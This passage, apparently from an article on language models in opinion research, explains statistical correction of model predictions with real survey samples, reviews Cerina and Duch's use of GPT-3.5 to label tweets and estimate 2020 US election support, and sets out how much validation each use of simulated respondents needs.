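| Corrected predictions | ±3.7 points | ±5.3 points |
| Corrected predictions, weighted | ±3.5 points | ±4.5 points |

The less accurate model makes the estimate worse than having no model at all. The weighted version in the last row prevents this by relying less on a poor model:

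estimate = Y_n + λ(F_N − F_n), where λ = Cov(Y, F) / [Var(F) × (1 + n/N)].

If the predictions are unrelated to the real answers, λ is 0 and the estimate is just the average of the real answers. In the example, λ is about 0.72 for the better model and 0.38 for the worse one. Even the better model makes 400 real answers only as informative as about 750, so it makes the survey cheaper but doesn't replace it.

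The method works under these conditions:

- The human sample is random, or the researcher knows each person's chance of selection and weights the answers accordingly.
- The researcher uses the same model, prompt and settings for everyone, including the people in the sample.
- The researcher hasn't used the sample's answers to train the model or choose the prompt. Otherwise the errors in the sample will look smaller than they are elsewhere.
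- Each estimate gets its own correction. An 11-point correction for the whole public could be wrong for both parties, so an estimate for Republicans needs real answers from enough Republicans.

The method can help when a model imitates particular users, because each predicted post corresponds to a real one. For example, to estimate the share of hostile replies, a researcher could generate replies for 10,000 users and collect real replies from 400 others.

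The correction can't help when the researcher gives a model only a description of an event. The synthetic posts then have no real counterparts, so λ is 0 and they add no information. The correction also can't make up for posts that have disappeared from the platform.

### Reading real posts instead of writing new ones

In *Artificially intelligent opinion polling*, Cerina and Duch (2026) use a language model to read posts rather than write them. They collected tweets from US users who had mentioned Trump or Biden before the 2020 election. For each of 4,459 users, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo estimate traits such as age, sex, education, income and voting intention from the user's profile and ten tweets.

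Twitter users aren't a representative sample of voters, so the researchers reweighted the results. They divided the electorate into nearly 118,000 groups by state, sex, ethnicity, age, education, income and 2016 vote, and estimated each candidate's support in every group. They then weighted the groups by size, as in silicon sampling, but based their estimates of support on what real people wrote.

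Reweighting by traits isn't enough if a party's supporters are more likely to tweet than otherwise similar people. Cerina and Duch therefore add a correction based on national polls. Suppose 60% of the sampled users support the Democrat, but only 50% of people do in national polls. The odds of supporting her are 1.5 to 1 in the sample and 1 to 1 in the polls, so the correction divides the odds in every group by 1.5. A group with 75% support (odds of 3 to 1) would then have 67% support (odds of 2 to 1).

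The method came close to professional forecasts of the 2020 election. It typically missed the gap between the parties in each state by 6 percentage points, compared with 5 for the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. But adding the true national change since 2016 to each state's old result gave an error of only 3 points. This shows that most of the differences between states were already visible in the 2016 results, although the calculation couldn't have been used as a forecast because nobody knows the true national change before an election.

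Predicting which states would depart from the national trend is a harder test. The method explained 22% of the variation in these departures for Democrats and more than 40% for Republicans, compared with about 60% for FiveThirtyEight. Its 90% intervals for the gap between the parties were also overconfident, containing the true result in only 65% of states.

Adding more users didn't make up for having less information about each one. The error rose to 10 points when the researchers used 30,154 users but only five tweets from each. Some of the labels were also doubtful. In a sample of 1,000 users, GPT-3.5 would have placed about 590 more people in the group earning over $100,000 than human labellers did.

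GPT-3.5's training data ran to September 2021, so it could have included the result of the 2020 election. Cerina and Duch think this is unlikely to have driven their results, since the model labelled one user at a time and wasn't told what the labels were for. *The 2024 US Presidential Election PoSSUM Poll* (Cerina and Duch, 2024) provides better evidence, because it published estimates three weeks before the vote and found them broadly interchangeable with other pollsters'.

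This method solves a different problem than synthetic posts do. It estimates what the electorate thinks and discards what makes the online discussion distinctive, such as a few users writing most of the posts. It also depends on national polls, so it can't replace them. And it needs real posts, which is a problem on X because the developer agreement now prohibits inferring users' political views.

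### The best argument for simulation

Simulation is most valuable when the real data can't exist. By the time pollsters asked Americans about masks, politicians had already taken sides, so no survey could show what people would have thought otherwise. Kozlowski and colleagues argue that a model trained on older text preserves the opinions of its time, and that researchers can ask it questions nobody thought to ask then. They write that simulated respondents may be the best evidence available when researchers can't reach the people they want to study.

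They also give two practical reasons. A model can answer hundreds of versions of a question, which would exhaust any real respondent, so researchers can see how much the wording affects the answers. It can also explain its answers at length. GPT-3 repeatedly cited trust in institutions and the conflict between safety and freedom when explaining its simulated opinions about the pandemic. Researchers could look for the same themes in real posts.

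Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that even wrong predictions can be useful, because they may mark points where events changed public opinion in ways that earlier debates didn't foreshadow. This is harder to accept, because a wrong prediction could also be an ordinary model error, as the researchers acknowledge, and the simulation alone can't distinguish the two. Historical evidence might, so here too simulation is most useful for raising questions.

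### Which uses need the most validation?

The table runs from the uses that need the least realism to those that need the most.

| Use | Validation needed |
|---|---|
| Testing software and rehearsing an analysis | The synthetic posts have the right format and include awkward cases, such as empty or very long posts |
| Generating hypotheses | The result appears with several models and prompts, and the researcher then tests it on real data |
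| Making a human sample more precise | The sample is random, and the model makes a prediction for each person in it |
| Estimating the overall mix of opinions | The simulation matches recent real posts on the same topic and platform about as well as another real sample would |
| Estimating differences between groups | The simulation also matches within each group, and the relationships between traits and opinions are right |
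| Predicting the effect of a message, event or feed | The simulation has predicted the size of several real effects that weren't in its training data |

Even piloting can go wrong if researchers use the synthetic data to decide how many people to survey. The 2024 study of GPT-3.5 Turbo calculated from synthetic ratings that a survey of 33 partisans would have a 99% chance of detecting that hostility between the parties had grown since 2012. The real ratings imply that it would take roughly 300, because people vary more than the personas did and the real increase was smaller.

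When researchers use synthetic posts for hypotheses, even the robustness audits that Ye and colleagues propose would miss an error that every model shares. When Morris and colleagues combined GPT with Claude in 2026, the overall error hardly changed, which suggests that the two models made similar mistakes.

Predicting a message's effect is in one respect easier than estimating opinion, because errors can cancel. If a simulation overstates support for a bill by 10 points both with and without a campaign message, its estimate of the message's effect is still correct. But most messages probably change opinion by only a few points, so the two errors must be almost identical for the estimate to be useful. If the simulation is 10 points too high without the message and 13 points too high with it, a message that persuades nobody will seem to have won over 3% of the public.
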